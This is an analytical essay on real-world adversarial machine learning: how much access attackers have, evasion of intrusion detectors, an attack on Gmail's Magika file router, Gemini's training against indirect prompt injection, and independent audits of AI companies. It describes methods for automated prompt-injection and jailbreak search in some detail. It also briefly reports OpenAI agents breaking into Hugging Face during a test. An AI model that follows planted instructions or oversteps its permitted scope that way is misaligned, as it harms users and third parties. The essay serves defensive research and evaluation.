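| Backdoor (poisoning that makes the model react to a hidden trigger) | Access to the training data and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
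| Evasion with perfect knowledge | The model and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion with limited knowledge | A way to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (working out a general property of the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

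Every attack was therefore possible against somebody, but evasion was possible about eight times as often with limited knowledge as with perfect knowledge. This is the best evidence for the view that researchers concentrate on an unusual attacker.

Grosse and colleagues describe the systems in the 4.1% as vulnerable, but they measured access and did not test attacks on them. They also asked only about access that companies allow, which leaves out theft, leaks and reverse engineering. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned someone else's model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can study it and prepare attacks that may carry over to the company's version. This attacker's knowledge is between limited and perfect, even if the company has never shown its own model to anyone.

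Poisoning papers seem to give the attacker control over too much of the training data. Of the 16 papers in the review that Grosse and colleagues discuss, 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three allow more. Most companies don't let outsiders touch their training data, but an attacker might tamper with public material before a company collects it. In the survey, 30.3% of respondents used no public data, and 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. The team estimates that at most 10.7% took between 10% and 30% from public sources, and up to 30.3% took more.

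Even these figures probably overstate how much data an attacker could alter. A company that collects half of its data from the web takes it from many sites, so no one person controls that half. The shares are therefore upper limits, and the survey can't show how far below them the true figures are.

The mismatch is less clear for queries. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that respondents allow:

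| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the middle of the range, which is rare in practice, and they recommend attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

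An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries, so such an attack could be used against their systems. An attack that needed only a handful could be used against at most 44% of systems. Reducing the number of queries would therefore increase the share of systems an attack could be used against by less than a factor of two, and most existing evasion attacks were already usable against a substantial share. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this point for model stealing.

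The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of AI security and any of the access settings. They suspect that a company's business model and applications have more influence on how much access it gives. If so, many companies that limit attackers' access do so by accident, and a new product or customer interface could remove that protection without anyone treating the change as a security decision.

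### Why network intrusion detection is a hard target

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and alerts staff when something looks like an attack. It is a good test case for the dispute because outsiders normally can't see its decisions and have much less freedom to alter traffic than a photograph.

Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University examined both limits in a paper first released in 2023 and revised in March 2026. In the revision, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), they review attacks published since 2022. They arrange what an attacker would need in an attack tree, a diagram that splits a goal into the steps it requires, and mark the steps that seem doubtful.

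Like malware detectors, learned intrusion detectors usually work on features, such as a connection's duration, the number of packets and the size of the largest one. Many published attacks edit these numbers directly, although they sit inside the victim's system where an outsider can't reach them. A real attacker has to change the packets and hope that the features change as intended, and several things get in the way:

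- Some features have few possible values. An attacker can't raise a flag that is already at its maximum of 1 or choose a protocol number that nobody has assigned.
- Others depend on the victim. The size and timing of the replies come from the computer under attack.
- Features also constrain one another. A connection can't last longer if the gaps between its packets shrink in both directions and nothing else changes.
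- The traffic still has to do its job. A receiver discards packets with faulty headers, and changing the contents of a malicious database command will probably stop it working.

Suppose an attacker sends ten packets of 100 bytes each and wants to raise only the largest packet size. Padding one packet to 600 bytes does that, but it also raises the total from 1,000 to 1,500 bytes, the average from 100 to 150, and the standard deviation from 0 to 150. Some of these unwanted changes may make the connection look more suspicious.

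The attacker also can't see the detection system's decisions. Alerts go to the network's staff, so an attacker can't improve the traffic by trial and error as contestants did with the phishing detectors. Some papers assume that the attacker has broken into the detection system and can read its decisions. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that somebody with that much control wouldn't need gradients, and that the problem would no longer be one of machine learning.

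They consider three approaches at least partly feasible. An attacker can make random changes to traffic, look for indirect signs of how the system reacted, or train a substitute model using up-to-date information about the target's training data. Their experiments also indicate that regular retraining on recent traffic can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even when the new data contains no adversarial examples.

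elShehaby and Matrawy's conclusion that evasion remains impractical is convincing when an outsider attacks a system that a company built for itself. It is less convincing for products anyone can buy, because attackers can test their traffic on their own copy. elShehaby and Matrawy answer that installations differ, which makes a copy less useful, but it still helps. They also object that published attacks rarely check whether the altered traffic still does harm. That is a serious fault in the research, but it doesn't show that criminals would fail, since a criminal would soon notice if an attack had stopped working.

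The same two researchers nevertheless used a perfect-knowledge attacker to test their own detector in 2026. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, they call this attacker highly unrealistic but reason that a model that survives it should do better against weaker ones. They tried about 2,200 configurations and recommend a small network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU, a common function that outputs zero for negative input. When the attacker could change numerical features by half a standard deviation, fewer than 30% of attacks on this model succeeded. More than 50% succeeded against one deeper network and more than 60% against another, both of which used all 123 features and had gone through adversarial training.

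Their reasoning would be sound if they had used the strongest attacks available to someone with perfect knowledge. But all three of their attacks follow the gradient, and they attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, which is another name for the obfuscated gradients that misled so many designers of image defences. If they are right about the cause, an attacker who ignores gradients might do better than one who follows them. Random changes to traffic, which they regard as the most practical attack, are an example. They may be wrong about the cause, since ReLU is also common in image classifiers that gradient attacks easily defeat. Attacks that use no gradients, or adversarial examples made on their other models, would help to settle it. (The comparison also changes the depth, the features and the training all at once, so it can't show whether adversarial training would have helped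 the small model.)

An attacker with full access to a model but weak attacks can be less dangerous than a persistent attacker who can only query the model. Papers therefore need to describe what the attacker did as well as what the attacker knew.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Neither surveys nor feasibility studies can measure how often attackers with perfect knowledge appear. Survey respondents chose to take part, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. People interested in security may be more willing to answer, while companies with the most to hide may forbid their employees to.

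A more basic problem is that practitioners may not notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice one. The answers formed a bell curve centred on 50, roughly what one would expect if most people were guessing, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative.

Mink and colleagues list a few known attacks on real systems. In one, attackers corrupted the data behind VirusTotal's malware detection so that it flagged harmless files. In another, attackers got past the face recognition of the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. Mink and colleagues think there may be more such attacks than are reported, partly because they are hard to detect.

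Missed attacks also distort the recorded mix of attack types. Suppose attackers carry out 100 simple evasions and 20 that use gradients, and companies notice half of the simple ones but only a tenth of the others. The records will contain 50 simple attacks and two that use gradients, so gradient attacks will make up 4% of the recorded total, although their true share is 17%.

Finding an attack doesn't reveal how somebody made it, as a study of real phishing pages showed. A forensic method would have to work backwards from the altered input. If investigators had the original input and a likely model, they could check whether the changes follow that model's gradient more closely than they would by chance. But they would often lack the original, and an attacker who used a different model might leave a much fainter trace. Query logs may be more useful, because automated attacks often send long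 series of nearly identical inputs.

Forecasts are hard to check without such evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that the research company Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. The few recorded incidents suggest this was far too high, but nobody had a reliable count to compare it with.

### Incident data that would settle the dispute

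A useful record of incidents would start with a random sample of a system's decisions, including ones that raised no alarm. Investigators would look for successful attacks in the sample and record, for each one:

- what the attacker knew about the system and how they learned it
- which parts of the system they could reach
- how many queries they sent and over what period
- whether the attack exploited the model or went around it
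- how sure the investigators are of each answer.

A modest sample would be enough to test the claim that attackers don't use gradients. If investigators could establish the method behind 60 randomly chosen evasions and none involved gradients, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of evasions do. It would be harder to find 60 successful evasions that nobody had noticed and establish how the attackers made them. Tools seized from criminals could help, since their code shows directly whether they compute a gradient.

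The most relevant figure would be the share of successful attackers who knew the design of the defence they faced. If it were 1%, companies could reasonably give priority to defences that stop attackers who don't know the design. If it were 30%, a defence that depends on secrecy would be a poor choice for most companies. The figure would probably differ between industries, so a spam filter and a bank's fraud detector should have separate estimates.

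Incident data couldn't fully show which attackers to test against, because it describes attacks on past defences. Attackers who now succeed with a blurred logo have no reason to study a detector's design, but they may have one if a new defence blocks blurred logos. A company that wants to know how long a defence will last therefore still needs someone to attack it with full knowledge of its design.

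### Reporting both kinds of attacker

One paper can report both results, which would resolve much of the dispute over publication. The authors would disclose the whole design and measure how often attacks succeed at several levels of access, as in the example of the two image services. They could base their main claim on the level they consider likely, give evidence for that choice, and still report the result against an attacker with full access.

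Reviewers could then judge the authors' claim. A defence that withstands an informed attacker who can only send queries would deserve publication, even if it fails once the attacker has the model. If knowing how the defence works is enough to break it, it would not deserve publication, except perhaps as an easily implemented temporary measure that the authors describe as one.

Reporting results for several levels of attacker knowledge or access also helps check the tests, because the attacks' success rate should never fall as either increases. If it does, the authors need to fix the test before they claim anything.

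For an intrusion detector, the levels of attacker might be one who makes random changes to real traffic, one who prepares attacks on a substitute model, and one who searches for attacks using the detector's parameters, including with gradient-free methods. The first two would use packets that still carry out the intrusion, because a company would face packets like these. The third could alter the features directly, as long as the paper presents the result as a test of the model, not a forecast of what criminals will do.

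## Does cooperation with companies improve deployed defences?

Only the company that runs a system can put a defence into use. Apruzzese and colleagues expect closer cooperation with companies to improve security, and Schwinn and colleagues rely on industry to scale up academic discoveries. A joint paper isn't enough to show that either is happening. "The Attacker Moves Second" had authors at three rival AI companies, so their researchers can work together, but this doesn't show that any product became safer.

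Better evidence would be a product that changed, an attack that became harder to carry out, or a protection that reached users. Two papers from Google come closest to providing it.

### The fix for Gmail's file router

The best-documented case is the attack on Magika, which routes Gmail attachments to malware scanners. All ten authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven had also co-written the paper that introduced Magika. No university took part, so this was cooperation between researchers and a product team inside one company.

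Nasr and colleagues got permission from the Gmail team before testing the live service, and they sent malicious files only to their own accounts. They needed little inside information for the attack because Google had already published Magika's parameters. They sent several files through Gmail to confirm that it behaved like the published version. Google's help mattered more for the rest of the work, for which Magika's developers supplied 1,130 test files, ten for each of 113 file types, and Gmail's developers helped evaluate possible defences.

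The attack adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a published method for finding strings of text that jailbreak language models. It has three steps:

1. Find bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive.
2. Use the gradient to see which of these bytes affect Magika's answer most.
3. Try many replacement values, keep the one that brings Magika closest to a mistake, and repeat.

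The researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing five bytes when they ignored whether the file still worked, but needed to change 13 when it had to keep working. The five-byte figure covers all the file types, while the 13-byte figure covers seven common ones. The need to keep the malware working therefore gave Gmail little protection.

An attacker also has to get past the rest of Gmail's defences, and the researchers report one demonstration of this. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed and altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools. They also removed the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending straight to its PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file, and a computer running Ubuntu still opened it as a PDF. On some other systems, the recipient might have had to restore the ending by hand. The demonstration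 shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

The team then looked for a defence, starting with simple ones. Gmail could retrain Magika and keep the new parameters private, which would force an attacker to prepare the file on a substitute model. With one substitute, changing ten bytes worked only 35% of the time. But attackers who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as if they had Gmail's own parameters. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads failed in the same way. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model was trained against ten-byte changes, and to below 90% with 15-byte changes.

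The defence that Google eventually deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. Accuracy fell when the researchers tried more rounds, because these hide the file's patterns from the model as well as from the attacker. Attackers can train substitute models with their own keys, but a change that fools a model using one key usually has a different effect on a model using another. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

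| Model | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | The model's parameters | 13 | 90% |
| Private retrained version | One substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| Private version with scrambling | 512 substitute models | 50 | 20% |

The fall from 90% to 20% doesn't measure the effect of the scrambling alone, because the attacker in the last row has also lost access to the parameters. Someone who stole the new parameters and the key could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues also accept that an attacker who can query the deployed model many times would do better than one who relies on substitutes. They aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection.

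The case still meets all three tests. Gmail changed, the attack now takes far more computing power, and users got the protection without having to do anything. However, outsiders have to take some of this on trust. Google released the code for the defence but not the proprietary training data. The researchers withheld the attack code to keep criminals from using it, although universities can ask for access. No outsider can easily measure how often attacks succeed against Gmail's current version.

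### What training changed in Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer effort, in which a team at Google DeepMind has attacked successive versions of Gemini, Google's language model, since early 2024 and used the results to train later versions. All fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them also took part in the Magika study.

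In the tests they report, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation, which contains hidden instructions to pass on private data such as the user's passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the right function with the right data, so a program can score it exactly. Three automated attacks search for instructions that work:

- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions whose results come closest to the desired function call.
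- Actor-Critic has one model propose instructions and another suggest improvements, based on how likely Gemini was to comply.
- Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make compliance more likely.

It cost less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences.

The team used these attacks to generate thousands more examples. They paired each one with a response that did what the user asked and ignored the hidden instructions, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool. The figures below are for attempts to steal a passport number.

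| Tool | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47 percentage points, which they write as 47%. As with DeepSec, the average is misleading because a real attacker would pick the best method. The best attack through email became about half as successful, but the best attack through the calendar remained almost as successful as before. Training stopped nearly all the attacks made of random text but far fewer of those written in ordinary language.

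The table can't show exactly how much of the change came from training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made the ordinary-language attacks more effective, in which case the training helped more than the table suggests. Gemini 2.5 without this training would have been a better comparison.

Continuous testing prevented one serious mistake. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have thought Gemini 2.5 much more robust than it was if they hadn't designed new attacks for it. They also tested eight other defences with three attacks each. The adapted attack did worse than the original in eight of the 24 cases, so they recommend running both.

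One of those eight defences was a warning to Gemini, placed after the untrusted text, against revealing private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate through the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning had already reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this test a short instruction lowered the attack's success much more than the training did. Shi and colleagues are cautious about recommending the warning because users sometimes want Gemini to share private information with someone they trust, and because it may work less well against attacks that need several steps.

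The training data went into Gemini 2.5, so this work also changed a product, and it made some attacks harder. Outsiders can check even less of it than of the Gmail fix. The published results cover only two of the many functions the team tests, and mostly the smaller Flash models. The team also tested Gemini without the additional safeguards around the public version. An outsider who attacks the public version might well find a weakness but couldn't confirm that the underlying model's rate is 53.6%.

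### A shared catalogue and shared tools

Most companies don't have a research laboratory like Google's. Shared institutions might help them by collecting what others have learned, and two American ones have tried this in different ways.

Raff and colleagues took most of their eight attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal at each stage and the method used to reach it, and it includes case studies and countermeasures. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for contributing to a phase of work that ended in April 2026. The 16 include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, but no university.

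Anyone can propose a case study, an attack technique or a countermeasure for the catalogue. Since September 2024 there has been a separate website for reporting incidents, which MITRE (2024) compares to the exchange of safety data that it runs for aviation. MITRE accepts reports from anybody and gives an anonymised version to a group of trusted contributors. This should make companies more willing to report, but the public doesn't see everything the group learns.

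The value of such a catalogue depends on how carefully MITRE checks what people send. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new process for submitting material but not how MITRE decides whether a case is accurate. Readers get some help from the grades that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced to show how strong the evidence for each technique is. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

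ATLAS has grown quickly, from 13 case studies when MITRE (2021) launched it to 33 by September 2025. By August 2026, EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, was listing 57 case studies, 35 countermeasures and 170 techniques, including subdivisions. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists about 101 main techniques. The increase in case studies doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks, because MITRE also made contributing easier and began publishing monthly updates.

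There is some evidence that people use the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. MITRE (2026) applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can manage a user's email and calendar. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new technology, suggests that teams consider the catalogue for threat modelling, because they often overlook risks when they lack a shared vocabulary. But using a catalogue to describe attacks does not in itself stop them. Evidence of an effect on defences would be a company that blocked an attack, or changed a product, because of something in the catalogue.

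In 2019, the US military's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It paid companies and universities to study why models are vulnerable, develop defences that work against many kinds of attack, and improve testing. The public tools from the testing work include Armory, which runs attacks and defences in repeatable scenarios. GARD also helped fund IBM's existing Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attack and defence implementations. MITRE contributed photographs of real scenes containing printed patterns that mislead object detectors, and Google contributed a self-study course in breaking defences.

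Some of GARD's work has outlasted the programme. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* used IBM's toolbox for its count of evasion defences, and Google's course appears to be the source of the tidy exercises in AutoAdvExBench. GARD clearly helped other researchers, but it is much harder to tell whether it protected any deployed system, because a testing tool improves a product only if the product's developers run it and act on the results.

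ATLAS probably reaches companies more directly, since their security staff help write it, but GARD's tools can measure whether a defence works. A company would need both kinds of help to improve its product.

### Why joint projects are hard to arrange

In *Collaboration is not Evil*, Pennekamp, Buchholz and colleagues (2021) draw on their experience to describe the practical obstacles to working with companies. They work on manufacturing security rather than adversarial machine learning, for example on ways for factories to share machine settings without revealing secrets. A university group that wanted to study a bank's fraud detector would still face many of the same obstacles.

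Companies often don't have the necessary data in a usable form, or they worry about what sharing it would reveal. They may also not know what researchers could do for them. Researchers often don't understand a company's processes well enough to choose a realistic problem, and they may not know whom to ask. If both sides agree to work together, the researchers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see any data.

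Confidential data also makes published results hard to compare. Suppose one team tests a malware detector on a company's private files and reports that 20% of attacks succeed. A second team develops another defence, tests it on a different company's files and reports 10%. Nobody can say which defence is better, because the second company's malware may have been easier to detect. Pennekamp and colleagues recommend that researchers share data and code so that others don't have to repeat evaluations or rebuild earlier work, but a confidentiality agreement may forbid such sharing.

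Their own group belonged to a research cluster of more than 200 people in over 35 institutes, and more than 20 spin-off companies could supply problems and data. A small group that studies spam filters is unlikely to have these advantages.

The Google teams avoided most of these obstacles because everybody worked for the same company, which may be why they provide the clearest examples of changed products. For the same reason, their success is weak evidence of what a university and a company could achieve together. Comparison is still a problem even at Google, because an outside team can't test a rival to Gmail's scrambling on the same training data.

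### Would the companies have made the changes anyway?

Even a clear sequence of attack, fix and deployment doesn't establish that cooperation caused the improvement. Successful projects are more likely to become public, partly because companies can often decide what gets published. The Gmail team approved publication of the Magika results, but it might not have done so if they had revealed a weakness it couldn't fix.

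This kind of selection can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. If ten of 40 joint projects lead to a better product and the other 30 achieve nothing, the true success rate is 25%. But if eight of the successes and six of the failures become public, readers will see 14 projects with a success rate of 57%.

Companies might also have made the same changes without a research partner. Magika's developers worked for a company with plenty of security expertise, and they had said openly that Magika wasn't designed to resist attacks and had invited people to send adversarial examples. Outsiders can prompt a fix without a joint project, as when the developers of the AI agent Manus fixed the flaw that Salt Labs had found.

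There is some evidence, though, that cooperation helps. Gmail had come to rely on Magika for some file types despite a warning from Magika's developers, which suggests that a fix wasn't already on the way. The research also changed which fix Gmail chose. Retraining the model privately would have been quick and would have defeated the original attack most of the time, and a company working alone might have settled for that. But the researchers showed that a determined attacker could get around it. Exposing the weakness of an easy fix seems the most plausible way for a research partner to improve a defence, though this rests on one example.

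University research can also reach products without a joint project. The Gmail attack builds on a published method for attacking language models, and one of the attacks used to train Gemini adapts another. Google's researchers could have read both papers without signing an agreement, though two of them, Nasr and Carlini, co-wrote the first. If research reaches products mainly through publication, universities may do more for deployed defences by publishing good attacks than by negotiating access to a company's systems.

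### A study of reported flaws

A simple study would record when each flaw was reported and when the company fixed it, then compare companies that have research partners with those that don't. This would be better than relying on published successes, but companies with partners probably also have larger security teams.

To tell whether partnerships help companies fix flaws faster, researchers need records from before the partnerships began. Suppose companies with academic partners typically take 40 days to fix a flaw, and the others take 90. If the first group took 60 days before it had any partners, and the second took 110 over the same earlier period, both groups improved by 20 days and there is no sign that partnership helped.

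The study would also need a strict definition of a fix, because a company can block one malicious email within an hour and remain vulnerable to a slightly different one. It should count a flaw as fixed only if a separate team with a set budget can't exploit it again after studying the change. Unfixed flaws have to stay in the data, because leaving them out would reward companies that ignore their hardest problems.

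A randomised study could go further. Companies would agree in advance to take part, and a coordinator would register each flaw as soon as somebody reported it. A research team would help the company design and test fixes for a random half of the flaws, and the company would fix the other half from the reports without the researchers' help. The team that attacked the finished fixes wouldn't know which ones had involved researchers. Because each company would have flaws in both halves, differences between companies would affect the comparison much less.

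If companies properly fixed 50% of flaws alone and 70% with help, the study would need about 93 flaws in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The total of 186 is over three times the number of case studies ATLAS had by August 2026. Flaws from the same company are also likely to resemble one another, which would raise the number needed. Staff might apply what they learned from the researchers to the flaws they handled alone, which would make cooperation look less useful than it was. The coordinator should therefore also check whether the unaided fixes improved over time.

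Companies may be reluctant to reveal how long they leave customers exposed. Pennekamp and colleagues designed a system that uses encrypted data to let manufacturers compare their performance without disclosing it to competitors. A similar system could let companies contribute their repair times to the study without showing them to one another.

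## Can researchers who depend on company access stay independent?

A company that gives researchers access to its systems can usually choose the researchers, what they examine and what they publish. The Gmail team approved publication of the attack on Magika, for example, but could presumably have refused. People who favour cooperation accept such conditions because they see no other way to study a deployed system. Others want researchers to have rights instead of relying on partnerships. They want companies to promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests a product in good faith, and some want legislation on independent reviews.

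Outside researchers with ordinary accounts can study any question and publish what they find, but they see only the product's outputs. The company can show them far more by letting them work inside it, but it then sets the terms. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit outside evaluators, and their agreements show how much independence a company will accept when no law requires it.

### What an evaluator can establish at each level of access

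Most outside audits of leading commercial models had relied on queries alone when Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more. The main levels of access are these:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test questions, write attacks by hand, try attacks made on other models | That a particular failure exists |
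| Scores (the probability of each possible output) | Search for inputs that bring the model closer to failing | The same, often with less effort |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Follow gradients, alter the model's internal numbers, train it further | Whether the model has harmful abilities that its refusals hide, and which part causes a failure |
| Internal documents, data and staff | Read training records and earlier test results, question the developers | How a fault arose and what the company did about it |

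Querying a model can't show that it has no faults. Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Queries also can't show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter that blocked the model's answer. If it came from the filter, an attacker only has to get past the filter to get the answer.

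Access to the weights helps with both problems. Further training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures, so an evaluator who can train the model can find out what it would do without them. Casper and colleagues also discuss models that tailor their answers to a user's politics. An evaluator with queries could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, but identical answers would clear the model only on those questions. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal numbers which politics the user had stated, that would be stronger evidence. (A failed classifier has the same weakness as a failed attack, though, since a better one might succeed.)

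Internal documents let an evaluator check the company's reasoning as well as its model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that it had removed from its public risk report.

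*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least query access, which carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues. Customers use the model together with its filters, so an audit of the weights alone would miss how the two work in combination.

Deeper access also helps less with language models than with image classifiers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that query-only attacks on language models can be competitive. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates companies' models and so benefits from wider access. Readers can still judge the argument without assuming its authors are neutral.

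### Permission to test without an invitation

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that even queries can get a researcher's account suspended. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. After an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

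The companies' terms of service forbade many of the tests that had uncovered jailbreaks, and a breach could lead to a lawsuit as well as a ban. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a New York Times lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose less sensitive topics, or shared findings only with close contacts, because they didn't know what a company would tolerate. Much of their evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who did such work. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the risk deterred altogether, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

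They ask companies to make two promises:

- Under a legal safe harbour, the company won't sue researchers who follow its published rules for testing and reporting.
- Under a technical safe harbour, it will try not to suspend their accounts, and will offer an appeal and restore access if it suspends one by mistake.

In return, researchers test only the permitted systems, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and delete any private data they come across. A company can promise not to sue, but it can't protect researchers from criminal prosecution, which is a real risk for someone testing whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures.

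One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can judge afterwards whether the person followed the rules. Suspensions are harder, since a company has to decide quickly whether a stream of dangerous requests comes from a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, give them traceable accounts and take responsibility for any misuse. This would stop the company from choosing the researchers, but only if it didn't also choose the vetting organisations. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

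Bug bounties already offer a limited version of this bargain. A typical one works as follows:

1. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that it will pay for.
2. A researcher finds a flaw and sends the company instructions for reproducing it.
3. The company's staff confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is and pay accordingly.
4. The researcher keeps the details confidential until the company fixes the flaw or an agreed period ends, usually 90 days after the report.

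The scope of the legal protection in such programmes matters most for adversarial machine learning. In 2024, that protection mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as access to another customer's account, so a researcher who jailbroke the company's chatbot might lose their own account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, who still found the wording ambiguous.

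Ordinary bug reports also go to one company, but attacks on language models often work on several, as the emails from Microsoft's contest did. In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and shared channels for passing a report to every company it may affect. The form could also help others reproduce the flaws if it recorded the exact model version, settings and number of attempts.

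Safe harbours protect a researcher's choice of topic and right to publish, but they don't provide model weights, documents or interviews. A researcher who relies on them alone stays in the first row of the table.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits, investigated the break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

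There was far too much material for three people to read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Access to a company's records is therefore worth little without enough time and staff to read them. (Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

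РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation, says OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main findings survived. That is reassuring about the conclusions, but emphasis affects what busy readers take from a report, and outsiders can't compare the published version with the draft.

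The consequences for OpenAI's own staff may matter more. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would be a problem for evaluators who depend on interviews.

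### The evaluators who moved in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites anonymous sources in reporting that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

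Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that went much further than those reports had suggested. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the third. Six of its people have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

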